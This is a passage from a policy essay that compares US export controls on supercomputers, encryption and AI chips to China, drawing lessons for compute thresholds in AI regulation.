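Reinsch had the better argument about whether a well-funded weapons laboratory could obtain a few machines. GAO was right that nobody had measured how hard this would be or what preventing it would cost. Reinsch's argument was partly circular, since fast computers were plentiful abroad largely because the United States had allowed companies to sell them, though a stricter rule could not have recovered the computers already sold.

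### Telling civilian buyers from military ones

The Commerce Department approved 395 export licences for these computers in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997, although GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain the whole drop. Meanwhile, exports grew quickly. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies shipped 3,967 machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more, including 220 to the third tier. Companies now screened most of these customers themselves, and they earned money only if the customer passed.

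Two Russian cases soon showed the weakness of this arrangement. The administration had turned down applications from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to sell supercomputers to the ministry that ran Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that he had obtained American machines anyway. Silicon Graphics had sold them without a licence to the institute that runs the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory. The company's head said Russian officials had told him the computers were for environmental science. Johnston notes that the institute described its work on nuclear explosives on its website, and that a Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed it as a weapons design facility.

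In the other case, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. McLoughlin and Fergusson, who put the number at 16, report that after two years of negotiation Russia agreed to move the machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

China was harder to police because many of its state-owned companies had close ties to the army. Until June 1998, it also refused to let American officials visit exported computers. Where officials could visit, they could normally confirm only that a computer was still in place. To learn what it was calculating, experts would have had to examine its internal data, which GAO called costly and intrusive. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the computers had low distinguishability.

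Congress tightened the rules in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and officials had ten days to object. The Commerce Department also had to inspect every such machine after delivery. Reinsch complained that this forced his staff to spend time and money on buyers they already trusted. By January 2002 the department was about 700 inspections behind, and some of the computers on its list were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

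### The rising limit

McLoughlin and Fergusson trace the later increases. From 1999 the dates below are those on which the president announced each change.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Most destinations |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Most destinations |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Third tier |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Third tier |
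| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Third tier |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Third tier |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Third tier |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Third tier |

In 2000, the government stopped setting separate limits for civilian and military buyers. The civilian limit rose 27-fold between January 1996 and March 2002, when the last increase took effect. It doubled about every 15 months, slightly faster than chips were improving.

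If the US government had kept its 1996 limits on supercomputer exports, ordinary office computers would have needed export licenses by 2004. Most new desktops that year ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which is 31 to 62 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992. All of these exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers in Russia and China, and many exceeded the civilian limit too. Lawmakers who write compute thresholds for AI face a similar choice between a fixed number and one that changes over time.

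When officials raised the limit in 2002, they still followed the rule's lower bound by keeping the limit above what the market was about to offer, but they had largely stopped using the upper bound. A single Itanium processor, then new, was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them reached 190,000. The government reportedly chose the new limit so that companies could sell that server. Of the 192 American defence programs in the House committee's count, only 22 had run on machines above 30,000 MTOPS. The new limit still restricted the machines needed for the most demanding simulations of nuclear weapons, which required a million MTOPS or more.

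By then many experts had given up on MTOPS as a measure. In 2000 and 2001 the congressional auditors, the Defense Science Board (which advises the Pentagon) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a think tank) all recommended dropping it. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 legislation required him to keep them. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

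In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance". This is a count of the high-precision additions and multiplications a computer can do each second, measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. The United States adopted it in 2006. The new measure better separated machines built for heavy scientific calculation from mass-market ones, but buyers could still combine many permitted computers.

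### How clustering defeated a limit on single machines

A cluster is a group of independent computers joined by a network. Software divides a calculation into parts, sends each part to a different computer and combines the results. The export rules applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could order many permitted machines and connect them into a cluster that exceeded the performance limit.

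Early clusters wasted much of their theoretical speed. When one part of a calculation needs results from another, computers sit idle while data crosses the network, and the slowest component holds up the rest. Calculations that split into nearly independent parts lose much less time this way.

In 1995 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, expected that by 1996 users could connect machines with a combined rating of 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS, according to the House Select Committee. After six months to a year of programming, such a cluster could do roughly the work of one 20,000-MTOPS computer on a limited set of problems, or between a quarter and a half of its theoretical speed. A buyer could build it from 20 to 40 computers of just under 2,000 MTOPS each, none of which would have exceeded even the military limit for Russia and China.

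In 1998 specialists still disagreed about how mature clustering was. A GAO official told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that even the Stanford researchers did not think clustering alone should determine the limits. Within a few years, better software and cheaper network equipment had made clusters of standard parts a common alternative to supercomputers.

Buyers could also upgrade a single machine by adding processor boards. Johnston cites reports that Chinese buyers had taken 1,900-MTOPS computers past the 2,000 limit this way, although the agencies that GAO asked had no evidence of such upgrades. To address this, two of the Stanford authors proposed in 1998 that officials rate every computer at the highest speed it could reach when fully expanded. That remedy does not work for clusters, because almost any computer can become part of one. Some officials considered restricting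 fast network equipment instead, but critics pointed out that it was cheap and that other countries sold it.

Defining an AI threshold by training compute avoids this flaw, because the threshold counts all the operations in a training run, no matter how many machines share them. But enforcers still need to know when separate machines are working on the same run. Current export limits on AI chips are more like the old supercomputer rule, because they apply to individual products.

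### Time gained and sales lost

Trade advocates and supporters of export controls both cite India as evidence. Cray applied in 1990 for permission to sell a supercomputer there, and the deal collapsed in 1993 while the government was still reviewing it. By then India had developed its own supercomputer, which it marketed in competition with Cray. Trade advocates say the United States lost a sale and created a rival. Supporters of export controls say the refusal set back India's secret nuclear weapons work by four years, a claim Johnston attributes to an unnamed American official. India certainly waited longer for a fast computer, but it is much less clear that the wait delayed its bomb designers, since developing even the American nuclear arsenal took less computing power than many workstations had by 1998.

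The estimates of the economic damage also come from interested parties. The Council on Competitiveness, which favoured freer trade, said in 1994 that American companies lost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the controls then in force. Reinsch said that the relaxation of 1996 affected more than $10 billion in exports. He also feared for national security, because the armed forces bought less than a tenth of the industry's output but depended on research that export profits paid for. But when GAO asked exporters in 1998 whether the new notification rule had reduced their sales, they said that nothing had changed.

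By the end, the controls affected very little trade and denied foreign buyers very little, because the government had raised the performance limit so often. In fiscal year 2005 the Commerce Department approved 13 licences for fast computers, worth nearly $4.4 million in total, while the United States exported computers worth about $46.5 billion.

The claim that the controls caused a useful delay is convincing for the years when supercomputers were rare and depended on their makers, but much weaker after 1996. For calculations that could easily be split among many computers, a competent team could probably make up for a refused licence with the six to twelve months of work that the Institute for Defense Analyses described. The delay would have been longer for calculations that clusters handled badly, including some that mattered to weapons designers, but nobody in the government had measured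 it.

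## Encryption exports: a limit lifted because commerce needed the restricted part

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s its users were mostly soldiers, diplomats and spies, and American law put it on the Munitions List alongside weapons. Then people began to shop and bank over the internet, and ordinary software needed the same strong encryption that the government was trying to keep from foreigners. By the end of 2000 the United States had given up most of its limits on exporting encryption.

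### Why encryption was a munition

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers intelligence by intercepting foreign communications, which strong encryption makes unreadable. A committee of sixteen experts, thirteen of them with security clearances, examined the export controls on encryption in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). They found that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products, since companies had to show officials a design before exporting it.

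Because encryption was classified as a munition, the State Department could take as long as it liked over an export licence and refuse it on general grounds, and no court could review the decision. The Commerce Department, which handled dual-use goods, had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreign companies already sold an equivalent.

### What an extra bit does

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. Someone who intercepts a message can try them all, which is called a brute-force search. Adding a bit doubles the number of possible keys and so doubles the search time, but the user hardly notices the difference.

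In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long that machine would need to try every key of a given length. On average, a search succeeds about halfway through.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days |
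| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

A machine a billion times faster could try all the 56-bit keys in about a minute and a half, but would still need more than 10¹⁶ years to try all the 128-bit keys.

These figures apply to the key that scrambles the message itself. Two computers first have to agree on that key, often with a public-key method such as RSA. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. Factoring is much quicker than trying every possible key, so RSA keys have to be longer than message keys. The committee thought that about 1,024 bits was appropriate for protecting a 56-bit message key.

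### From munitions licences to retail sales

Until 1983 every encryption export needed its own State Department licence. Officials then loosened the rules in steps, and by 1990 they had transferred control of products that only verify identity or detect tampering to the Commerce Department. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, control of mass-market software could also be transferred if its message keys had no more than 40 bits and its RSA keys no more than 512. The committee could find no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. Products made only for banking transactions could use keys of any length.

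The government next offered to allow exports with longer keys in return for access to those keys. In August 1995 it proposed easing exports of software with 64-bit keys if an approved third party held copies that officials with legal authority could obtain. In October 1996 it announced a plan for key recovery, a broader term for such arrangements. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later ones.

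In November 1996, President Clinton ordered that control of commercial encryption exports move to the Commerce Department, while products designed for military use remained munitions (Clinton, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1996). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the order into effect on 30 December.

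Key recovery did not become the norm. In January 2000 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* allowed American companies to sell, without a licence, any encryption product to foreign firms and individuals, and widely available "retail" products to foreign governments too. In October the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* dropped the distinction between government and private buyers in the European Union and eight other countries.

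### Why the government gave way

Online commerce was probably the main reason the limit was lifted. The government had exempted banks, then the main customers for encryption, because it accepted that the financial system needed strong protection. The same reasoning applied to shops and their customers once they began sending payment details over the internet. In 1999 officials extended special treatment to online merchants, insurers and health-care organisations. The exemptions kept spreading until they covered nearly all private buyers.

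The 40-bit limit had also become embarrassing. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to decrypt an order form that Netscape's browser had sent in "secure" mode. The decryption took eight days, and he noted that many people had access to as much computing power.

The export limits also left many Americans with weaker encryption, although the law let them use any encryption they liked. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in shops and offered a 40-bit version for download, and far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit module. About half of the American industry's sales were abroad, and companies did not want to support two versions of each product. The supercomputer limits of the same years had no comparable effect on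 American buyers.

Companies lobbied hard, but their estimates of lost sales are weak evidence. The Software Publishers Association cited losses of $160 million in 1993, while the Business Software Alliance estimated that $6–9 billion of revenue was at risk. The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Encryption was usually a small part of a larger product, and customers seldom explained why they had bought from someone else. The committee did think the market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year and would grow. Officials said they approved nearly all applications, but their figures were no more reliable as a guide, because companies said they had not applied when early talks suggested a refusal.

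Critics also argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. By March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. That number overstates the competition. The company had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products it listed, and the committee found that some of the foreign products had serious flaws described in their own manuals. One accepted a single character as a key. A government study found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. Foreign competition was not yet well established in 1996, but companies had good reason to fear it.

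Lawsuits also put pressure on the government. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed two to one in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government issued the new rules before the rehearing. Another judge had dismissed a suit by the engineer Philip Karn, whom officials had allowed to export a book of printed encryption code but not a disk with the same code. The government faced a real risk of losing, but mainly over published source code, so the litigation does less to explain why it also freed finished commercial products.

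The National Research Council report cautiously advised the government to relax the controls without abolishing them. It recommended making 56-bit products easy to export and letting approved companies buy stronger ones if they agreed to hand over readable text when the law required it. The committee expected 56 bits to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a $250,000 machine that could find a 56-bit key in days. The report lent credibility to reform, but the rules of 2000 went well beyond its recommendations.

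### What the delay was worth to intelligence agencies

Senior intelligence officials told the committee that their ability to read foreign communications would decline in the long run, and they wanted to postpone the decline. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world, because American products dominated the market and foreign companies had not filled the gap.

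Export controls helped intelligence agencies mainly by keeping ordinary traffic unencrypted. Much intelligence work consisted of searching huge volumes of unencrypted messages for the few that mattered, and encrypting most traffic, even with 40-bit keys, would have made that search vastly harder. The controls had less effect on major powers, which designed their own ciphers, and on the most closely watched foreign targets, which would often not have bought American products. Officials therefore worried about free programs such as Philip Zimmermann's PGP, which encrypts email. The committee remarked that two copies abroad posed no plausible threat, but that 20 million might.

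The committee's public findings describe this benefit only in general terms, because many details were secret. Encryption was also little used inside the United States, where no export rule applied, so some of the delay abroad must have come from lack of interest. The committee still thought that keeping some controls would "buy time" for the agencies to adjust. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary limit, but only while the extra time is worth more than the harm the limit does, and that harm was growing with every new online business.

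### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

The export rules kept causing harm long after their repeal. Web browsers and servers protect their connections with a protocol called TLS, formerly SSL, and begin by agreeing on which ciphers to use. In the 1990s American servers had to work with both strong domestic browsers and weakened foreign ones, so the protocol included "export-grade" ciphers, which many servers still supported in 2015.

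That March, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) had found it by testing how TLS software handles unexpected messages, as they describe in *A Messy State of the Union*. An attacker between a browser and a website changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade RSA, and the server replied with a 512-bit key. Software on Apple and many Android devices had a bug that made it accept this key even though it had not requested export-grade RSA. The attacker could then factor the key and read or alter the traffic.

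The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Attack of the week* (2015) that factoring an export key took about seven and a half hours and cost $104 in rented computing. Many servers kept the same key until they restarted, so an attacker could factor it once and use it against many visitors. Scans suggested that up to 36.7 percent of 14 million secure sites, including the NSA's, accepted such keys.

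FREAK also affected a March 2015 election in New South Wales, Australia, where people could vote online through a page that loaded a script from a vulnerable outside server. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes how an attacker could have exploited this. About 66,000 people had voted before officials removed the script, according to *Design of Distributed Voting Systems* (2017).

Another attack, Logjam, targeted Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers create a shared secret over an open line. Each combines a private number with a large public prime, and an eavesdropper must work backwards to find a private number. Most of that calculation depends only on the prime. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, completed that part in a week for each of two 512-bit primes, and could then break a connection that used either one in about 70 seconds.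 Of the secure sites among the million most popular domains, 8.4 percent were vulnerable, and 92 percent of those used one of the two primes. The attack worked even on browsers without bugs, because the protocol itself let an attacker pass off an export-grade prime as an ordinary one.

Export policy was only part of the cause. Website operators could have switched off the old ciphers at any time after 2000, and FREAK also depended on a programming error. But both attacks relied on weak options that companies had built to comply with the export rules. If a government makes companies sell a deliberately weakened product, that product may stay in use after the rule is lifted.

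### The dangerous product was the useful one

Commerce needed the same strong encryption that the export limits restricted, because a key that stops a thief from reading a credit-card number also stops an intelligence agency from reading a terrorist's message. By contrast, power stations don't need weapons-grade uranium, and most businesses in the 1990s could manage without a supercomputer. A limit on key length could have satisfied both commerce and the NSA only if it allowed keys that the agency could break but criminals could not. A student with one computer could break a 40-bit key, and any longer key that suited both sides would have become unsafe for commerce as computers improved.

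Officials tried several ways of separating harmful uses from legitimate ones. They exempted software that only checked users' identities, but the same algorithms could also hide messages. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for verifying users, removed all its encryption code to avoid breaking the rules. Officials also exempted banks, but that distinction stopped being useful when every shop began to take payments online. Key recovery would have changed the product itself by adding a way to retrieve its keys, but customers feared that someone else might get them.

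The controls that remained in 2000 applied mainly to products designed for military use and to some sales to foreign governments, neither of which ordinary commerce needed. A capability threshold for AI would face the same difficulty wherever customers pay for the skill that makes a model dangerous. For example, a model that can find flaws in a company's software for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker.

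## AI chip exports to China: a narrow limit on a product in mass demand

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell their most powerful AI chips to China. As with strong encryption, ordinary businesses want the restricted product, because the same chip can train a frontier model, answer a chatbot's users or choose which advertisement to show. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the 2023 revision of the rule by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, states the aim of holding back China's military modernisation and surveillance without interfering unduly with commerce. By the end of 2026 the restrictions also covered memory chips, rented computing and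 many sales to Brazil and Thailand.

### How the rules define a controlled chip

Regulators multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. The result is its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes the results roughly comparable. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition mattered because a large training run divides its work among thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

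Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connection runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the chip met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, the same chip with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It then slowed the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. Chinese companies could buy the H800 without a licence, although its TPP was more than three times the limit.

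The October 2023 rule dropped the test of connection speed, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. To stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips, officials added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of as little as 1,600 now required a licence if its density reached 5.92. The A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, has a density of 6.04. Looser controls applied to weaker data-centre chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

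Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was an H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection (GB per second) | Density | Status for sales to China |
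|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Controlled from October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Controlled from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Controlled from April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licences possible from January 2026 |

Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new piece of text, so memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic does. This made the H20 good for inference, though it was weak for training. TPP did not account for memory speed, just as MTOPS had not in the 1990s.

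All of these designs were legal, and Nvidia's competitor AMD made one too, the MI308X, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. When a government publishes a numerical limit, manufacturers know what they may sell, and a company with a large market at stake will build up to it.

### From chips to countries, weights and rented computers

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, eighteen close allies and partners could import chips almost freely, while most other countries each faced a cap equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred.

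The rule would also have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. It exempted open-weight models, and also closed models less powerful than the best open one, since foreigners could already download something better. The limit would therefore have risen whenever a developer published the weights of a stronger model.

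In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. Officials formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, only in November 2026. The provision on weights was the closest the United States had come to limiting exports of frontier models themselves, and nobody had tested whether it would work.

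In April 2025 the US government required a licence to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In July the US government reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China. China then restricted H20 imports.

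In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200. It was a generation behind Nvidia's newest chips, but Institute for Progress researchers noted that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters that month mainly used chips from the H200's family. A rule in January 2026 then let officials consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), exports to China could not exceed half of the equivalent sales in the United States, sellers had to screen the users, and the chips had to pass through an American laboratory so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

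Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. But Beijing limited imports, in some cases reportedly tying approval to purchases of Chinese chips. James' *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that the first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent came only in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland.

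Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, which American rules had generally allowed. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent company.

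The new limit is much lower than the frontier. An allowance of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40 percent of their full 16-bit speed, those chips would do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a ninth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, a 2023 model. One reason to set the limit low is that developers could split up a large job. Tang and Tran report that several experts in their working group thought that if a job could be split among ten clusters, the monitoring threshold would have to be ten times lower than the job itself. The November rule also adds up computing across linked data centres. Both precautions bring more ordinary customers under the rule, so even a limit aimed only at frontier training has to cover a good deal of smaller-scale computing.

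### How much computing power China has

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies owned, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share had been falling. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and computers rented abroad.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's total computing power, and it would raise the country's share of the world's to roughly 8 percent.

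The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations, then scales up to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by their likely sales. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, because no one knows how much smuggling goes undetected. American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, so a few large schemes may account for much of the total. Customs records are also consistent with large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

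Small military buyers are even harder to stop. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and institutes, most of them with ties to the government and the defence industry, had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. The official who defended the looser supercomputer limits in 1998 made the same point when he said China needed perhaps ten machines. For weapons research that needs only a few dozen chips, the controls are probably only an inconvenience. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands, and at that scale even a limit that some buyers evade can make a large difference.

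The size of China's data centres shows that difference. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's largest. It estimates the site's electrical capacity from cooling equipment visible in satellite images and uses Huawei's sales to infer which chips are there. Its central estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times that computing capacity. The estimates for Horinger range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top figure would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

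Huawei cannot quickly make up the shortfall. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia produces the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which went on sale in 2022.

### DeepSeek's chips and the dispute over distillation

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models surprised American companies in early 2025, is moving to Huawei hardware. It reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has enough memory to make roughly 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so DeepSeek's plan would use about half of them.

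Chinese developers have also begun to train large models on domestic chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that most developers would still rather train on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented.

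Chinese developers can catch up with fewer chips through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model runs on American computers, so chip export limits don't affect that part of the work. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

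On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. China's embassy in Washington had already dismissed a similar White House accusation as "pure slander" and said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

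Distillation is a common technique, and the dispute is over false accounts and other ways of getting round the American companies' access restrictions. It is less clear how much distillation explains the Chinese companies' progress. The agencies' wording is probably too strong, since these companies also have their own researchers, many smuggled and rented chips, and access to published methods.

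### Who paid, and what governments traded

Nvidia had the most obvious reason to resist the export limits, since China supplied about 13 percent of its revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, lobbied for months before the H200 decision. He called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", arguing that Chinese developers who used American chips would keep depending on them. The head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

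Huang resigned in November 2026, days before the new rule on rented computing. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). His interim successor, Colette Kress, replied that demand for newer chips would protect total revenue. If she is right, the controls cost Nvidia much less than its lobbying suggested, because AI chips are scarce and other customers will buy what China cannot, though the cost would rise if that demand weakened.

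China's retaliation hit companies that had nothing to do with AI chips. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. In October 2025, after Washington extended its trade blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars and weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to suspend the rare-earth controls and the blacklist extension for a year.

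American officials also bargained with the chip limits. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that renewed H20 sales were part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. The H200 decision followed a summit with Xi and brought the Treasury a quarter of the value of each sale. The decision would have let China buy chips with the same arithmetic speed as the H800s banned in 2023. A government that believes a chip endangers national security has little reason to allow its sale in exchange for a tariff, and such bargains make it harder to persuade allies that the controls are purely about security.

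The controls therefore widened and loosened at the same time. They spread from finished chips to memory, rented computers and countries that might pass chips on, mostly because buyers had found ways around the earlier rules. Yet in 2026 China could legally buy a much more powerful chip than before. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

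### A lead in chips and a market for Huawei

Supporters of the controls can point to a very large gap in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. It warned that three million H200s would have given China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

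The gap between the best models is much smaller. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year while the United States kept its advantage in chips. That was somewhat early, but *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on the industry, estimates that the United States led by only three to six months before the latest restrictions and by nine months after them. China has stayed within a year of the frontier with perhaps a twelfth of the world's AI computing power. More chips would still help it serve more users and run more experiments, so the controls may have limited how widely China can use AI more than how good its best models are.

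Critics say the controls created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. There is good evidence for this on the demand side. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of new AI computing power after the restrictions on the H20. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has since put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. But China was already subsidising its chip industry in 2014, and Huawei released its first Ascend training chip in 2019. Offering China better chips did not reverse its policy either. The H200s held in Hong Kong could do more than seven times as much arithmetic as the whole Horinger site, and Beijing still kept them out. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry.

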